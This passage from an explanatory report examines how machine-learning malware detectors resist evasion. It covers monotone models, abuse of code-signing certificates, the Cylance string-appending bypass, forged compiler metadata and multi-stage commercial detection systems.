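| MalSets with sums instead of maximums | 0.363 | 0% |

Using maximums improved detection but by itself did almost nothing to stop an attacker who knew the model. The monotone final layer stopped the attack but lowered F1 by 0.097, about a fifth. Sums are also safe in the last row because the small network's outputs are never negative, so added strings cannot cancel out the contribution of existing ones.

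Whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the comparison. When nobody attacks, MalSets is about as good as LightGBM and DeepDrebin, with a lead smaller than the variation between training runs. A developer who replaced either with MalSets would therefore gain the guarantee without losing accuracy. But DRMD is clearly better than MalSets on ordinary apps, and so is the same design without the constraint, which shows that the constraint itself substantially reduces accuracy.

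The constraint reduced MalSets' F1 score by 20%, a smaller loss than for the older designs, which lost 23% (a linear model), 37% (LightGBM) and 65% (DeepDrebin). Herzog and colleagues partly credit the use of all strings, but their figures don't support this as an explanation for the smaller relative loss. With the text model and only 10,000 strings, the loss was 18%. Using every string made both the constrained and unconstrained versions more accurate, but it helped the unconstrained one more.

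The text model isn't essential either. A monotone version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text model scored 0.405, slightly above MalSets, although its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 strings also improved monotone LightGBM, from 0.239 to 0.282, and the non-negative DeepDrebin, but made the linear model worse. In most of these tests, a larger feature set made a robust detector more accurate, probably because more of the malicious apps had a feature that set them apart from benign ones. The monotone Windows models also had much lower AUCs with 40 hand-picked features than with the full EMBER set.

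Herzog and colleagues tested only Android apps and only additions. Moving the method to Windows would be harder because a set of strings describes only part of a PE file. They note that Windows detectors also use byte histograms and header values, which are not sets of strings. The imported and exported function names in EMBER's records would fit the method, and MalSets could process them as text without hashing them first. To extend the guarantee to the whole detector, a designer would have to leave out or recode the share of zero bytes and the linker version, and the guarantee would still not cover packing.

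## What products in use show

Antivirus companies have used several of these ideas in products that real attackers have tried to evade. But the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders seldom learn which features a commercial detector uses. No vendor seems to have published a comparison of the same product with and without disputed features such as file size, linker version or byte histograms. Evidence from products in use can show that a kind of feature has misled a detector, or that a defence is practical, but not how much a product would gain or lose by dropping the disputed features.

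### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

In 2019, Microsoft described how it had applied Incer and colleagues' proposal in its antivirus product, Defender. The first monotone models went into Defender's cloud service in late 2018. They were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features, and they ignored trusted certificates and all other signs that a file was harmless. Three monotone models were running by the time of the 2019 account.

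Microsoft ran monotone models alongside its ordinary classifiers and combined their outputs in what it calls stacked ensembles, because the monotone models detected less malware overall, as in the academic experiments. It reported that one monotone model "uniquely blocks" malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This suggests that the approach was useful in practice, but Microsoft's account doesn't include a false-positive rate, and a few widespread files could make up much of the total.

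The guarantee also covers only the monotone model's score. If a benign score from an ordinary classifier can outweigh it in the ensemble, an attacker can still hide a file by adding content. Incer and colleagues avoided this by flagging a file whenever either classifier did. In its account, Microsoft does not say whether its ensemble works this way.

Some of Defender's protection comes from running its models in the cloud, rather than from the features they use. Attackers used to test new versions of their malware offline until one escaped detection. To test against Defender's cloud models, they have to do it where Microsoft can watch, or not test.

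### A valid signature on ransomware

Microsoft's main example was LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers used against industrial companies in early 2019. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, found samples with a valid signature from ALISA LTD, a company that had received a certificate from the certificate authority Sectigo. Trend Micro's *What You Need to Know About the LockerGoga Ransomware* names two more companies whose certificates the attackers used, Kitty's Ltd. and Mikl Limited.

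A digital signature is one of the easiest features to read. The PE Malware Ontology records it, and experts in the classification game often looked at it. A valid signature shows that someone with a certificate signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the program does. It suggests that a file is probably harmless because most malware authors haven't bothered to get a certificate, but an attacker can get one by impersonating a real business.

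Cisco Talos thinks security software may examine signed files less rigorously. NioGuard Security Lab reports, in an analysis reposted by Malware News, that signature-based antivirus engines missed one LockerGoga sample when it first reached VirusTotal, "supposedly" because of its certificate. The certificate may not be the reason, because engines also miss new files for other reasons and the analysis includes no test of the same file without its digital signature.

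The sample was not packed either. NioGuard notes that packing might have drawn attention by raising the file's entropy. In the work of Anthony and colleagues, an expert endorsed four rules, three of which require a high-entropy section. Those three would probably have missed this file.

A more specific feature, "signed by an established publisher", would have helped. It is as readable as "signed" but much harder for a malware author to fake. Incer and colleagues' detector counted a signature in a file's favor only if it came from an established publisher, so a certificate in the name of ALISA LTD would presumably not have counted.

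Criminals now buy signatures as a service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen identities. Each certificate was valid for 72 hours. Customers, including ransomware groups, paid thousands of dollars to have their malware signed. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the signatures made malware more likely to pass security checks. Faking a signature therefore costs far more than faking a linker version, but some attackers are willing to pay for it.

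Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), an analysis by an AI agent, describes a malicious library from November 2026 with a misleading signature, made with a new certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. The attackers had also padded the library with 101 MB of random bytes, which would have drastically changed its size and byte histogram, features that experts drop. The analysis attributes the padding to the fact that some scanners and sandboxes don't accept uploads above 100 MB. If a scanner rejects a file for its size, the choice of features doesn't matter. EMBER2024 also leaves out files above 100 MB, so its results don't cover such cases.

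### Harmless strings in a commercial detector

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) gives the most detailed public account of how a commercial detector works. It describes an antivirus product from Cylance that scored files with a neural network, using about 7,000 features. Some came from properties that an analyst would recognise, such as section names and the number of imports related to process injection. The product also sorted each file's timestamp into one of 3,523 date ranges, so it used build metadata of a kind that the ontology leaves out.

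Many of the features depended on which known strings a file contained. The researchers judged strings much easier to change than features such as the number of sections. When they added text from a popular computer game to malicious files, the scores moved sharply towards benign. In a test of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as harmless after this change. The effect remained when they added only the known strings from the game, a small part of its text. This suggests that those strings mattered more than the amount of added content.

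BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company attributed the problem to one type of feature that an attacker could manipulate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the technique worked 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests.

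In response, Cylance made the software that reads files detect tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features "most susceptible to tampering". The third change is a case of a vendor dropping features because attackers could easily change them. But Cylance did not name those features in its statement, and because it made all three changes together, outsiders cannot tell how much the removal helped.

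The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough freedom to evade detection. It reasoned from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers more than they are limited in those fields. Its doubts look reasonable given the later attacks on EMBER's features, which got more than 90% of detected files past one classifier.

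Microsoft presented its monotone models as a defence against this type of attack, but it did not report testing the attack on Defender as a whole.

ReversingLabs, another security company, claims its detectors are "mainly based on human-readable indicators" that summarise a file's behaviour. It says these indicators help people understand why the software flagged a file. Its own tests suggest that readability did not make the indicators robust. When the company added indicators found only in benign files to the feature vectors of test samples, its model's predictions moved towards benign. Adding header features, which were mainly checks for departures from the file format, moved predictions towards malicious.

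ReversingLabs then trained the model on randomly altered feature vectors. It reports that alterations changed far fewer verdicts after this training, with no loss of performance on unaltered files. But the tests also used random changes, at most ten per sample, and did not use altered working files. An attacker would look for the most effective changes, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to a determined attack.

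### A forged record of the compiler

Real attackers have also forged compiler metadata. Malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the 2018 Winter Olympics. The security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that the malware's file-wiping component had the same compiler metadata in its Rich header as earlier malware from a different hacking group, Lazarus.

The Rich header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the file referred to a Windows library that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts rebuilt similar code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different Rich header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header to make Lazarus look responsible.

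This confirms that attackers can replace compiler metadata without breaking a program. It is weaker evidence that they do so to evade machine-learning detectors, since the attackers here were apparently trying to mislead investigators. Copying a header from known malware could even make a detector more likely to flag the program.

The forgery also shows that an expert can learn more from build metadata than a classifier that treats each field as accurate. The Rich header was false, and its mismatch with the code was evidence of tampering. EMBER2024 records the header's entries as hashed columns and has no feature that directly compares them with the code. Such a feature would be readable, and to evade it an attacker would have to forge a header that matched the program, which takes more care than copying one from another file.

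### Malware that every engine first missed

To test detectors on harder files than ordinary malware, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had detected at first. At least five unrelated engines detected each file when VirusTotal scanned it again 30 days or more later. This "challenge set" is closer to the malware that gets past products in use, although nobody knows how many of the files were written to evade machine learning.

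Joyce and colleagues tested boosted trees with the full EMBER2024 feature set on ordinary malware and on the challenge files, using the same benign files both times. They report AUC and PR AUC, which is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. PR AUC falls when a detector ranks many benign files above malicious ones, especially when malware is rare. Each row of the table gives results for a classifier trained on one type of Windows file.

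| Files | AUC, ordinary malware | AUC, challenge set | PR AUC, ordinary malware | PR AUC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PE files | 0.9982 | 0.9661 | 0.9983 | 0.6354 |
| 32-bit programs | 0.9984 | 0.9689 | 0.9986 | 0.6646 |
| 64-bit programs | 0.9989 | 0.9503 | 0.9990 | 0.4651 |
| .NET programs | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 0.9981 | 0.8539 |

For all PE files, the chance that a random benign file outscores a random malicious one rises about 19-fold, from 0.18% in the ordinary test to 3.4% in the challenge test. The fall in PR AUC looks larger, partly because fewer than 2% of the files in the challenge test are malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. The same detector would get a lower PR AUC on the challenge test even if the malware were no harder to recognise.

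The mix of malicious and benign files cannot fully explain the challenge result. Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from training. Malware made up only 0.9% of that test, compared with 2% in the challenge test across all file types, yet the PR AUC was 0.899, against 0.572 in the challenge test. The challenge files, which had got past every engine, were harder to detect than files from unfamiliar families.

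The classifier used the full feature set, including readable details of signatures and strings, and still had trouble with these files. Joyce and colleagues did not retrain it with any feature group removed, so the disputed features could have helped or hurt on the challenge set. A benchmark like this would be a good place to test this, because it contains malware that real products missed.

### The stages around a static classifier

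Commercial products rarely rely on one static classifier. Because companies keep their designs secret, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built 37 research systems modelled on what companies have disclosed. Each has three stages:

- signatures, meaning 236 rules that match known malware, plus a list of known harmless Windows files
- boosted trees using EMBER's features
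- a neural network that analyses what a program does in an emulator, which imitates Windows

In the standard system, the second stage can flag a file but cannot clear it, so every file it doesn't flag goes on to the emulator, which takes at least four seconds per file on average. The other 36 systems save time by also letting the second stage clear files whose estimated probability of being malware is very low. The highest probability at which a file can be cleared ranges from 0.01% in the strictest of these systems to 3.7% in the most permissive.

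Ponte and colleagues added harmless content to 700 malicious files. They designed the additions to evade the first two stages, or substitutes for those stages when the attacker did not know the real ones, and then tested the files on the complete systems. In the standard system, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know the rules, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Some of the content added without knowledge of the rules could itself trigger one, so the signatures may have stopped part of the 75% because of the added content rather than because they recognized the malware.

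The standard system was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. Letting the second stage clear files weakened the other systems, because an attacker who fooled that stage avoided the emulator. Reducing the training data weakened them further. One fast system trained its third stage on only 3,373 emulator reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard system. It still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, but its third stage stopped almost none of the attacks that passed the first two.

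All 37 systems used the same EMBER features, so the differences between them came from the other stages, the thresholds and the training data. A product may therefore be hard to evade even if its static classifier is fragile. If the static classifier can clear files by itself, the product may be easy to evade despite carefully chosen features. Real products could be weaker than these results suggest because Ponte and colleagues did not attack the emulator stage directly or test packing separately, and their attacks could not adapt to the complete system's responses.
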